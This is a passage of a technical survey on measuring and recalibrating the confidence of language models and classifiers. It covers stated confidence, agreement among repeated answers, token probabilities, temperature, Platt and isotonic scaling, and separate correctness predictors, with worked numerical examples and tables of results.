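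Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a Brier score of 0.367. A calibrated estimator's expected score is the average of p(1 − p), where p is its reported confidence. That average cannot exceed 0.25, so this model was badly miscalibrated however hard it found the questions. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score of a blind guesser who always reports 0.25. But a model that is right 60 per cent of the time and always reports 0.60 is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24, so ffrench-Constant and colleagues are too harsh in treating a score above 0.1875 as evidence of poor calibration.

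Small reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, do much worse. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, collected ten responses per question from three open models with up to about 8 billion parameters, using a large set of mathematics problems. Stated confidence bunched at a few high values whether the answer was right or wrong, and fewer than 5 per cent of responses gave a figure below 0.5. They then tested one of the models, Qwen3-8B, more widely:

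| Qwen3-8B before further training | Right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight sets of mathematics problems | 59% | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| Eight sets of general questions | 45% | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.66 |

A user who took the model's figures literally would have done worse than one who assumed 0.5 for every answer, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. The figures were still somewhat useful for ranking answers.

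A provider can train a model to report better numbers, but the bunching is hard to remove. One method rewards the model for a right answer and subtracts the squared difference between its confidence and the outcome. This lowered ECE on the mathematics problems to 0.14. But accuracy fell by 39.1 per cent from an easier set of problems to a harder one, while mean confidence fell by only 9.7 per cent. Wang and colleagues explain mathematically that this kind of training adjusts each confidence value in proportion to how often the model produces it, so a model that almost never reports 0.3 gets almost no training in when to report it. Showing the model examples with evenly spread confidence values beforehand brought ECE down to 0.09, but an outsider cannot do that to a provider's model.

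A related problem with larger commercial models is that the same confidence score can mean different things for different models or tasks. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave several of them a quiz on reading charts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 were both right on 97.1 per cent of the items, but their average stated confidence was 97.9 and 89.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 97.8 but was right on only 84.3 per cent. In a harder task, searching a folder of financial documents, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 83 per cent of the time even when the folder held only the relevant documents. A stated confidence of 98, about right for the quiz, would be 15 points too high there. Sánchez also writes that models in the document task stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong, though the task had only 41 questions, each asked three times.

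*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on one narrow task and similarly found that, in five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed between models by large and stable amounts, so the number mainly indicated which model had answered.

The evidence on agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps, is a little more encouraging. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), confidence consistently exceeded the success rate under all three methods of asking for it but was still useful for ranking.

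The way a model is asked for its confidence also affects the answer. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) gave a model cases in which it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14 per cent of them when it answered in words, in 27 per cent when it could abstain, and in 80 per cent when it had to pick a number on a scale where 5 meant certain. Words did best in that test, but they are coarser than probabilities. After the confidence training that Wang and colleagues studied, the labels "low", "medium" and "high" gave an AUROC of 0.74 on mathematics, compared with 0.82 for probabilities. An estimator should therefore try a few formats on a labelled sample before choosing one.

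Much of the overconfidence probably comes from training. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* cites an account by Xie and colleagues in which training models to imitate examples tends to produce calibrated confidence, while training them to maximise a reward makes them overconfident. Commercial models usually get both kinds of training. So stated confidence is best treated as a score that may or may not rank answers well, not a probability, until someone has checked it against outcomes.

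### Agreement among repeated answers

A language model's answers tend to vary more when it is unsure, so the estimator can ask the same question several times and use the share of answers that match the one the user received as the score. If seven of ten match, the score is 0.7. Researchers call this self-consistency. It needs no special access, but ten answers cost about ten times as much as one. With an image or tabular classifier, the estimator can vary the input instead, but the changes must be small enough to leave the right answer unchanged. Cropping out the edge of a lesion, for example, may change the right answer.

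Matching is easy when the answer is a number or a letter. In free text, counting exact matches would treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as a disagreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solve this by grouping answers before measuring how much they vary. In the version that needs only text, the procedure is:

1. Ask the question n times. They used ten.
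2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. Another model makes this judgement, either a general language model or a smaller one trained to detect implication. "Canberra" implies "a city in Australia", but the reverse is false, so these answers belong in different groups.
3. Compute the share of answers in each group, p_g = n_g/n.
4. Compute the entropy, −Σ_g p_g ln p_g.

Entropy is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing and rises as they spread over more groups. High values suggest a wrong answer, so the negative of the entropy serves as the score. Suppose an estimator asks a model ten times for the capital of Australia. Some possible results are:

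| Meanings of the ten answers | Share in the largest group | Semantic entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 Canberra | 1.0 | 0 |
| 7 Canberra, 2 Sydney, 1 Melbourne | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| 5 Canberra, 5 Sydney | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 10 different cities | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| 10 Sydney | 1.0 | 0 |

If the ten "Canberra" answers all had different wordings, an entropy over exact strings would be 2.30, the same as for ten different cities.

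Entropy and simple agreement can rank cases differently. The even split between two cities has lower entropy than the 7–2–1 split, even though its most common answer has less support. Entropy also measures the spread of all the answers to a question, so in the 7–2–1 case it is 0.80 whether the user received "Canberra" or "Melbourne". The share of answers in the same group as the user's answer does differ (0.7 for "Canberra", 0.1 for "Melbourne"), so it is the better choice for judging a particular answer.

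Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of task and model, using open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Its average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over exact wordings, which they computed from token probabilities. A version of semantic entropy that uses only the text of the answers performed about as well as one that weights each answer by its probability, so an outsider loses little by not seeing the probabilities.

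The grouping step can introduce its own errors. In one example, a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave the full date and others only the year, so the method put them in separate groups and reported uncertainty about a correct answer. Whether a year is precise enough depends on what the user needs, and the grouping instructions should treat such differences the same way the marking rule does.

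Long answers take more work to score because two paragraphs can agree on some facts and differ on others. One method, tested on biographies written by GPT-4, splits each text into separate claims and has a model write questions that each claim would answer. It asks each question three times, then measures the entropy over the new answers together with the original claim. The test used 150 claims about 21 people, or about seven per person. Each biography therefore needed at least 21 extra answers, plus the calls that write the questions and compare the meanings.

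### When the model repeats its mistake

The first and last rows of the Australian example have the same score, although one answer is right and the other is wrong. Repeated sampling estimates how often the model gives an answer with a certain meaning. That frequency is evidence of correctness only if the model's answers tend to vary when it is wrong. A model that has learnt a common misconception may repeat it every time, and more samples would not reveal the error. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and aim their method only at errors that change from one attempt to the next.

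Ten matching answers are weaker evidence than they look, even of how consistently the model answers. If the model departs from its usual answer 5 per cent of the time, ten samples will still all give that answer about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

Other models can expose some of the consistent mistakes. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, put each question to several models from different developers and compare the answers by meaning. Let s be a similarity between two answers, 1 if they mean the same thing and lower if they don't. Their method uses three quantities:

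- within-model variation = 1 − the average s between the model's own answers
- total uncertainty = 1 − the average s between the model's answers and those of the other models
- cross-model disagreement = total uncertainty − within-model variation

Suppose one model always answers "Sydney", and four others give that answer 100, 50, 0 and 0 per cent of the time. The first model's within-model variation is 0. If different cities have a similarity of 0, its average similarity to the other models is 0.375, so total uncertainty is 0.625. Their recommended score is this total. Because the total is the sum of the other two quantities, the within-model term cancels out, and the score measures how far the model's answers differ from those of other models.

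The experiments used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. They compared two answers from each of the five models with ten answers from one, so the number of samples was equal. Even in the 5 per cent of cases where a model's own answers were most consistent, the other models' answers differed from them more when the model was wrong than when it was right. Using total uncertainty instead of within-model variation raised AUROC by 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and by 0.13 on German-to-English translation. If a user had accepted the best-scoring 80 per cent of HotpotQA answers, 69.2 per cent of them would have been right instead of 66.2 per cent.

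They also tested two commercial models, both now old, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. For GPT-4o, within-model variation had an AUROC of 0.59 and total uncertainty 0.70. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 0.53 and 0.58, so the model's agreement with itself was barely better than chance and adding other models helped only a little. These results can't be compared directly with the 0.79 for semantic entropy, which came from different questions and smaller models, but they are a reason not to assume that self-consistency works equally well everywhere.

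Disagreement between models is informative when a question has one right answer and many possible wrong ones, because models that are wrong tend to give different answers. In summarisation, good summaries of one article can differ widely, so disagreement is a poor guide to quality. Gains were also small on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where accuracy at 80 per cent coverage fell from 75.0 to 73.0 per cent. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the small gains to the variety of valid answers. Another likely reason is that models trained on much of the same text learn the same misconceptions and so agree on wrong answers.

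The choice of comparison models therefore matters. They should be about as capable as the model under test and come from different developers, since slightly altered copies of one model would mostly repeat its mistakes. Weaker models can still help, though. A comparison model less than half the size of the one under test improved AUROC, and larger ones improved it more. (If the comparison model is much better, the user should probably just take its answer.)

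The method is useful to outsiders because it requires very little from the provider. Even an auditor who has only a log of past answers can put the logged questions to other models and compute the same average, using one logged answer instead of several. Hamidieh and colleagues did not test this version, which would presumably be noisier.

### Class probabilities and entropy

If the provider returns probabilities, the estimator can get a score from a single answer at no extra cost. A classifier computes a number z_k for each class k and turns these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function,

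p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The simplest score is the maximum class probability, the largest probability the model assigns to any class. Another is the entropy of the whole list of probabilities, −Σ_k p_k ln p_k. The two scores rank predictions identically when there are only two classes, but can differ when there are more. For example, the lists (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) and (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) have the same maximum, but their entropies are 0.72 and 0.95. If the probabilities were calibrated, the top class would be right 60 per cent of the time in both cases, so the maximum is the more direct measure of whether the answer is right. Entropy measures how much doubt remains across all the classes.

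The highest softmax probability often overstates the chance that the answer is correct. Training pushes the probability of the correct class towards 1, and a large network can keep raising it on the training examples even after it classifies them all correctly. That confidence carries over to new cases, on which the network makes more mistakes. Softmax also forces the probabilities to add up to 1 over the classes the model was trained on, so a classifier of skin lesions has to divide its probability among types of lesion even if the photograph doesn't show one.

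Language models can work in almost the same way on multiple-choice questions. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, take the probability of each answer letter as the next token and rescale the four probabilities to add up to 1. If A has 0.54, B 0.18, and C and D 0.09 each, the letters total 0.90, with the rest on other tokens, and the confidence in A is 0.54/0.90 = 0.60. In their preliminary tests on open models, the rescaled probabilities were consistently better calibrated than the confidence the models stated.

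Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that large models from Anthropic gave well-calibrated probabilities to lettered answer options, provided the prompt listed them. Replacing one option with "none of the above" hurt both accuracy and calibration. Most of the models had been trained only to predict text. A version trained further on human preferences looked badly miscalibrated until the researchers rescaled its probabilities, and commercial models have since had much more training of that kind.

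### The probability of a sequence

The probability of a free-text answer is the product of its token probabilities:

p(answer | question) = Π_i p(token_i | question, tokens before i).

This covers only one exact wording. Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of France as follows:

| Answer | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| "Paris" | 0.40 |
| "It's Paris" | 0.30 |
| "The capital of France is Paris" | 0.20 |
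| "Lyon" | 0.10 |

The model gives the right meaning 90 per cent of the time, but a user who receives "It's Paris" sees a sequence probability of 0.30. Splitting the probability among wordings makes scores too low and can also rank answers wrongly. If another question has only two answers, with one wording each and probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, the answer at 0.60 will rank above "It's Paris", although the model is far more consistent about Paris. Semantic entropy avoids the problem by adding the probabilities, or the counts, of all the wordings in a group, and the lettered format does so by leaving only one way to write each answer.

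A separate problem is that sequence probability falls as answers get longer. If every token has a probability of 0.95, an answer of 5 tokens has a sequence probability of 0.77 and one of 20 tokens has 0.36. The usual correction is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, p^(1/L) for an answer with L tokens and sequence probability p, which is 0.95 in both cases. Nikas and colleagues use a length-normalised likelihood like this for open-ended answers. But the mean can be high even when the most important token has a low probability. Suppose a user asks only for a year, and the answer is a 20-token sentence in which the year is one token. If the year has a probability of 0.30 and every other token 0.99, the sequence probability is 0.25 but the normalised value is 0.93. For short factual answers, the probability of the tokens that state the fact is a better score.

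Token probabilities are also harder to interpret for reasoning models, because the probability of the final answer depends on the reasoning before it. Once a model has written "so x = 12", it will almost certainly give 12 as the answer, so the token probability shows only that the answer agrees with the reasoning. Another run might reason differently and reach 15. Sampling several answers can reveal this, because each run starts the reasoning again.

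### The probability of "true"

To compute P(True), Kadavath and colleagues give the model the question and its own answer, followed by two options, (A) True and (B) False, and use the probability the model assigns to "(A)" as the score. This requires one extra call with a very short reply. It also avoids the problem that the same answer can be worded in many ways, since the model judges the answer it is shown and only chooses between two letters.

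Without worked examples, the method is poorly calibrated. P(True) was typically close to 0.5 for the model's own answers. Adding 20 examples of questions with proposed answers already judged true or false made it reasonably well calibrated, but helped less with separating right answers from wrong ones. These examples have to come from a labelled sample.

Performance also improved on short-answer tasks when the prompt showed the model several of its own answers before asking about one of them. If the task was to name the third president of the United States, the prompt might list James Monroe once, John Adams once and Thomas Jefferson twice, then ask whether James Monroe is right. The list gives the model alternatives to compare and some information about how often it produces each answer. The gain was smaller for long answers such as computer programs.

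Models have more trouble judging their own answers than answers from other sources. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models. The error that leads a model to a wrong answer can also lead it to rate that answer as true, so P(True) shares the main weakness of self-consistency. In tests by Farquhar and colleagues, P(True) had an average AUROC of 0.70, well below the 0.79 of semantic entropy, though it seemed to improve as models got larger.

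An estimator who cannot see probabilities can approximate P(True) by asking the model for its verdict many times and counting the share of "True" replies. With 20 replies, the share has a standard error of up to 0.11. This works only if the model's settings leave enough randomness in the replies, and the repeated queries remove the advantage that makes P(True) attractive, which is that it takes little computation.

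### Dropout sampling and ensembles

Someone who has the model's weights can use dropout sampling to get differing predictions from that one model. Many networks are trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some of their units at each training step. Dropout sampling continues this after training and runs the same input through the network perhaps 30 times, each time with different units missing. The estimator averages the class probabilities and measures how much they vary. This requires no retraining if the network already uses dropout, but each prediction takes 30 runs.

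A deep ensemble consists of several networks, often about five, trained separately from different random starting points. The average of their probabilities gives the prediction and a confidence score. One measure of their disagreement is the entropy of this average minus the average entropy of the individual networks. If two networks give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the average is (0.5, 0.5) and the disagreement is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. If both give (0.5, 0.5), the average is the same but the disagreement is 0. The distinction is useful because more training data might resolve the disagreement in the first case, whereas the input in the second case may be ambiguous.

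Training five networks takes five times as much compute as training one. That is often practical for a tabular model but rarely for a large language model, so Hamidieh and colleagues use models that other developers have already trained. Ensemble members trained on the same data can also learn the same errors, such as a systematic mistake in the labels, and will then agree on a wrong answer with high confidence.

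## Turning a score into a probability

Recalibration turns a score into a confidence estimate. The estimator fits a function g on a labelled sample so that g(s) is close to the share of answers with score s that are right, then applies g to the scores of new answers. This works with any of the scores in the previous section. It needs only the scores and labels, so an outsider can do it as well as the provider can. The common methods differ mainly in how flexible g is, and a more flexible g needs more labels.

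### Four ways to fit the function

Temperature scaling divides a classifier's logits z_k, the numbers that softmax turns into probabilities, by a constant T:

p_k = exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T).

A T above 1 flattens the probabilities and a T below 1 sharpens them, but the top class stays the same. The estimator chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on the labelled sample, which is the average of −ln p for the class that turned out to be right. An outsider who receives probabilities without logits can use ln p_k in place of z_k and get the same result, apart from rounding. If there is only one number p per answer, the method works on its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)):

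g(p) = σ(logit(p)/T), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Platt scaling adds a second constant, which shifts the curve as well as stretching it:

g(s) = σ(a·s + b).

The score s can be on any scale, so this method also works for an entropy or a score from 0 to 40. If s is a logit and b is 0, the method is the same as temperature scaling with T = 1/a. The estimator finds a and b by minimising log loss, which is ordinary logistic regression. If all ten labelled answers are right, the regression has no finite solution, because a larger b always fits better. John Platt, who proposed the method in 1999, avoided this by replacing the outcomes 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme targets. With ten right answers, the target for each is 11/12.

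Histogram binning divides the scores into bins and assigns each new answer a probability equal to the share of right answers in its bin. Someone has to choose the bins in advance.

Isotonic regression chooses its own bins, on the condition that g never decreases. The procedure is:

1. Sort the labelled answers by score and write down each outcome, 1 or 0.
2. Wherever a value is higher than the one after it, replace both with their average.
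3. Continue, treating averaged answers as one block weighted by its size, until no value is higher than the next.

For example, if five answers, ordered from lowest to highest score, have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the fitted values are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. This shows how the method overfits, since it gives all high-scoring answers a confidence of 1 based on only two examples.

### Recalibrating the invented sample

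In the invented sample of 1,000 answers, lowering a score of 0.95 to its true value of 0.90 takes a temperature of about 1.34, the ratio of the two logits (2.944/2.197). Lowering 0.70 to 0.60 takes about 2.09. No finite temperature can raise 0.40 to 0.50, because the logit of 0.40 is negative and stays negative when divided by a positive number, while the logit of 0.50 is zero. No single temperature can therefore correct all three scores, and the one with the lowest log loss is about 1.40.

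| Method | 0.95 becomes | 0.70 becomes | 0.40 becomes | ECE | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No recalibration | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.157 |
| Temperature scaling, T = 1.40 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.152 |
| Platt scaling, a = 0.73, b = −0.03 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.152 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.151 |

Platt scaling has a second constant but does no better here, because the correction required for this sample is not a straight line on the logit scale. Isotonic regression matches all three shares because the shares already rise with confidence. Histogram binning with one bin per value would give the same result.

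### How many labels each method needs

The ECE in the last row is zero because the function was tested on the same sample used to fit it. Isotonic regression and histogram binning copy the observed shares, including any chance variation, so their ECE on the fitting sample is zero by construction.

Suppose the true shares are 0.90, 0.60 and 0.50, and the estimator has only 100 labels. The shares fitted by histogram binning would miss the true ones by about 0.05 on average, hardly better than the original ECE of 0.07, yet the ECE on those 100 labels would still be zero. Chance error in each bin adds a_b(1 − a_b)/N to the expected Brier score on new answers, where N is the total number of labels. The three bins together add 0.58/N, which is 0.0058 with 100 labels, slightly more than the 0.0055 that perfect recalibration would remove. A temperature fitted on the same 100 labels would lower the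 expected Brier score to about 0.153, because only one parameter has to be estimated. Histogram binning would start to score better than temperature scaling at roughly 400 labels.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, measured how many labels each method needed on Laya, a model that reads a text and returns a probability for each option in a list. They fitted a separate function for each combination of question type and number of options.

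| Method | Numbers to fit | Labels per group for a similarly low ECE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 10 |
| Platt scaling | 2 | about 20 |
| Histogram binning | 1 per bin | about 40 |
| Isotonic regression | set by the data | about 80 |

With 320 labels per group, Platt scaling had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE). These figures come from 1,065 synthetic items that a language model wrote and labelled, so the ranking of the methods is probably more reliable than the counts.

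Labels also carry less information when the model is rarely wrong. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, recalibrated five open language models on three sets of mathematics problems. As few as 50 labels helped considerably, but a stable improvement required more labels on the easier sets than on the hardest one, because a small random sample of easy problems contains few confident mistakes. They suggest deliberately including more wrong answers, though the fit then needs the same reweighting as a fit to any other uneven sample.

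Cross-fitting avoids setting aside half the labels for testing. The estimator divides the sample into, for example, five parts, fits g on four of them and applies it to the fifth, then repeats this until every answer has a confidence from a function that was not fitted on it. This test is still easier than real use if all the parts come from the same source. Khan and Misri's average ECE over groups rose from 0.073 with random parts to 0.099 when they held out whole sets of questions.

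### Recalibration and ranking

If g is strictly increasing, it keeps answers in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change and recalibration cannot fix a score that fails to separate right answers from wrong ones. If right and wrong answers have the same distribution of scores, the best g assigns the overall accuracy to every answer. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) makes the related point that temperature and Platt scaling depend on answers with higher raw confidence already being right more often.

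*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that no function of the model's output, increasing or not, can reduce the part of the Brier score that remains after perfect calibration, which is 0.151 in the invented sample. A function that gives different outputs the same value can increase this part.

Isotonic regression can do this because its averaging creates ties. If 65 of the 100 answers at 0.40 had been right instead of 50, the groups at 0.40 and 0.70 would have been out of order, and the method would have given both a probability of 245/400, or 0.61. Merging the groups is reasonable if the reversal is real, but if it happened by chance, the user loses a useful distinction between them.

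With more than two classes, temperature scaling can also slightly change how predictions rank by confidence, although it never changes the predicted class. The previous section compared the probabilities (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) and (0.60, 0.20, 0.20), which have the same top probability. At T = 2, their top probabilities become 0.52 and 0.46.

An estimator can therefore have a low ECE after recalibration and still be useless. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) recalibrated the stated confidence of small language models, using half of each labelled sample for fitting and half for testing. NQOpen, like PopQA, is a set of short factual questions, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions. The table gives the ECE on the test half.

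| Model and questions | Raw | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic | Histogram |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.302 | 0.008 | 0.075 | 0.147 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.304 | 0.016 | 0.054 | 0.033 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.036 | 0.057 | 0.191 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.078 | 0.232 |

Temperature scaling did badly on the factual questions, probably because it cannot move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it. If a model is right 20 per cent of the time and its confidence is always above 0.5, even a very high temperature leaves an ECE of about 0.30. Platt scaling can shift the whole curve down, but its ECE of 0.008 may be low mainly because it gave every answer a confidence close to the overall accuracy. AUROC or the Brier score would show whether it did.

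### Fitting a separate function to each group

Giving g more information than the score alone can improve the ranking. In the invented sample, g could assign a probability of 0.95 to the routine questions scored 0.95 and 0.80 to the rare questions with the same score. This raises AUROC from 0.73 to 0.76 and lowers the Brier score from 0.151 to 0.148, which is lower than any function of the score alone can achieve.

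Using a separate function for each group matters most when the groups need opposite corrections. Laya was overconfident by 0.22 on questions with twelve options and underconfident by 0.05 on those with three to five. These errors partly cancelled, so the overall ECE was only 0.073. Khan and Misri found that using a single temperature for all questions raised the overall ECE to 0.173, while using one for each group lowered the average ECE across groups from 0.143 to 0.073.

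The separate temperatures raised coverage from 6.9 to 46.3 per cent for a user who wanted at most 10 per cent errors. But keeping the original confidences and setting a separate threshold for each group raised it to 45.4 per cent, so nearly all of the gain came from separating the groups.

When there are no obvious groups, clustering can find them. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) sorted code changes written by 14 language models into clusters of similar cases and fitted Platt scaling separately to each cluster. This worked better than a single fit, especially for changes that respond to reviewers' comments, but each cluster needs its own labels.

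### From image classifiers to language models

Temperature scaling became popular after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) showed how well it worked on the image classifiers of the time. Small neural networks from earlier decades had been fairly well calibrated, but the larger and more accurate ones that replaced them were overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5 per cent. With 5,000 labelled images set aside for fitting, temperature scaling reduced this to 1.3 per cent, histogram binning to 2.7 and isotonic regression to 5.0. Matrix scaling, which here had about 10,000 constants to fit instead of one, overfitted and raised ECE to 25.5 per cent.

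A one-number correction worked well, which suggested that these networks were overconfident in much the same way across the whole scale. Later evidence favours slightly more flexible functions. Berta and colleagues compared dozens of methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image classifiers, ranking them by Brier score. With two classes, the best on average were Platt scaling applied to logits and two similar methods with an extra constant. Histogram binning did well on ECE but often gave a worse Brier score than no recalibration. Isotonic regression did better when its steps were joined with straight lines. For older kinds of tabular model, no method consistently improved on the original probabilities, so an estimator should check that recalibration is needed before applying it.

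Those experiments did not include language models. In Ma and colleagues' tests on mathematics problems, isotonic regression beat temperature scaling in all 15 combinations of model and problem set when the score was the average probability of the answer's tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B on the hardest set, isotonic regression lowered ECE from 0.622 to 0.064, and temperature scaling lowered it to 0.091. When the score was P(True), they compared isotonic regression with full Platt scaling, and neither had a clear advantage. In one case isotonic regression raised ECE from 0.055 to 0.076, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.044. Because ECE favours step functions, these results do not show which method gives better probabilities.

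Nikas and colleagues compared temperature scaling, Platt scaling, isotonic regression and beta calibration on seven open language models with roughly 4 to 70 billion parameters. Beta calibration uses g(p) = σ(a·ln p − b·ln(1 − p) + c), so it can correct the top and bottom of the scale by different amounts. They fitted each function on one set of questions and tested it on others. All four methods greatly reduced calibration error, so the choice of method seems to matter less than recalibrating at all.

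In one study, altering a model's internal activations while it answered made its confidence estimates more useful for decisions, but for six of the seven models this gain disappeared once the original and altered versions were both recalibrated. Someone comparing two confidence estimators should therefore recalibrate both first, or the comparison may only show which one was better calibrated to begin with.

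For an outsider with a few hundred labels, Platt scaling on the logit is a sensible default. With only a few dozen labels, temperature scaling is safer, provided that predictions scored above 0.5 are usually right and those scored below 0.5 are usually wrong. Isotonic regression is worth trying once there are many hundreds of labels.

### Post-training and recalibration without labels

Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, often makes a language model more accurate but less well calibrated. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SupportCal*, measured an average ECE of 31.9 percentage points for 12 post-trained models on multiple-choice medical questions; the lowest was 20.6. The same models were generally better calibrated before post-training. Ma and colleagues also tested post-trained models, and every fitted temperature was above 1, ranging from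 1.67 to 4.48.

If the base model is better calibrated, its probabilities can replace labels. The estimator runs both models on unlabeled questions and chooses the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's. This works well when the two models choose the same option. Changing the temperature can't change which option the post-trained model ranks highest, so when the models disagree, the fit tends to flatten all its probabilities and can leave it underconfident. An earlier method, DACA, therefore ignored questions on which the models disagreed, but in Luo and colleagues' tests this often meant discarding between a quarter and half of all questions.

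SupportCal keeps those questions but gives them less weight. The steps are:

1. Give every question on which the two models agree a weight of 1.
2. For each of the others, divide the base model's probability for the post-trained model's choice by its probability for its own choice. If these are 0.36 and 0.45, the ratio is 0.8.
3. Compute the same kind of ratio for one or more other pretrained models of similar size, and take the average, say 0.5.
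4. Multiply the two numbers to get the weight, here 0.4.
5. Fit one temperature by minimising the weighted average distance between the two models' probabilities.

The table gives the average ECE in percentage points over 12 models on the medical questions and seven on mathematics problems. For SupportCal, it uses the better of the two versions tested on each.

| Questions | No recalibration | DACA | SupportCal |
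| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical | 31.9 | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| Mathematics | 26.4 | 7.8 | 5.7 |

Most of the improvement comes from using the base model, and the weights add a little more. The method can still leave a large error, as when six models classified the sentiment of tweets and ECE remained at about 15 points. Luo and colleagues did not compare SupportCal with a temperature fitted on labels, so their results do not show how much accuracy an estimator loses by working without labels.

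Few outsiders can use this method on a commercial model, because it requires the probability of every answer option from both versions of the model. It also works only for tasks with a fixed list of options. It is more useful for people running an open model whose base version is also public. Even then, they need graded answers to check the result, and Khan and Misri's results suggest that as few as ten per group may be enough to fit a temperature directly.

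## Separate models that predict whether an answer is right

Recalibration gives the same probability to every answer with the same score. A correctness predictor can separate such answers, because it can also use the question, the answer and the first model's past results. The recipe is nearly always the same:

1. Collect questions from the intended use, along with the model's answers.
2. Mark each answer right or wrong.
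3. Train a second model to predict the mark from the question, the answer, or features of either.
4. Check it on new questions, then use its output as the confidence estimate for new answers.

Training usually minimises log loss, which, like the Brier score, is lowest on average when the predictor outputs the true probability. The output therefore tends towards that probability if there are enough examples and the new cases resemble them. Platt scaling is the smallest predictor of this kind, with the score as its only input.

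An outsider can often build such a predictor from just a log of past answers. The main difficulty is getting labels, since most of the predictors below used thousands of answers marked right or wrong. Unlike some wrappers described later, none of these predictors guarantees an error rate.

### Earlier methods

The trust score, which Jiang and colleagues proposed for ordinary classifiers, needs no training at all. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*, describe it as a ratio of two distances:

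trust score = (distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one) / (distance to the predicted class).

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a skin lesion as melanoma. If the photograph lies at a distance of 2 from the known melanomas and 6 from the nearest other type of lesion, the trust score is 6/2 = 3. If the distances were swapped, the score would be 1/3, which would suggest that the classifier is wrong. In effect, the score compares the prediction with that of a simple nearest-neighbour classifier. An estimator needs only the predicted class and its own collection of labelled examples to compute the score, but has to recalibrate it to get a probability.

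Searching a large collection for neighbours is slow, and distances become less informative when each input, such as an image, consists of thousands of numbers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Corbière and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.879 for the trust score and 0.912 for the classifier's own maximum class probability.

Their alternative, ConfidNet, learns to predict what they call the true class probability. This is the probability p_y that the classifier gave to the class y that is actually correct. If a classifier gives melanoma 0.7 and a harmless mole 0.2, and the lesion is a harmless mole, the maximum class probability is 0.7 but the true class probability is 0.2. For a classifier with K classes, two facts follow:

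- If p_y is above 1/2, the prediction is right, because no other class can have a higher probability.
- If p_y is below 1/K, the prediction is wrong, because the largest of K probabilities that add up to 1 is at least 1/K.

Right and wrong predictions can overlap between these limits, but on CIFAR-10 the overlap was very small. The true class of a new image is unknown, so a small network called ConfidNet estimates p_y. It takes features from a late layer of the classifier and outputs a number C(x) between 0 and 1. Training leaves the classifier unchanged and minimises the average of (C(x) − p_y)² over labelled images. A second training stage also adjusts a separate copy of the layers that produce the features.

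| AUROC | Maximum class probability | Dropout sampling | Trust score | ConfidNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN (photographs of digits) | 0.929 | 0.928 | 0.927 | 0.932 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.912 | 0.907 | 0.879 | 0.921 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.859 | 0.867 | 0.844 | 0.872 |

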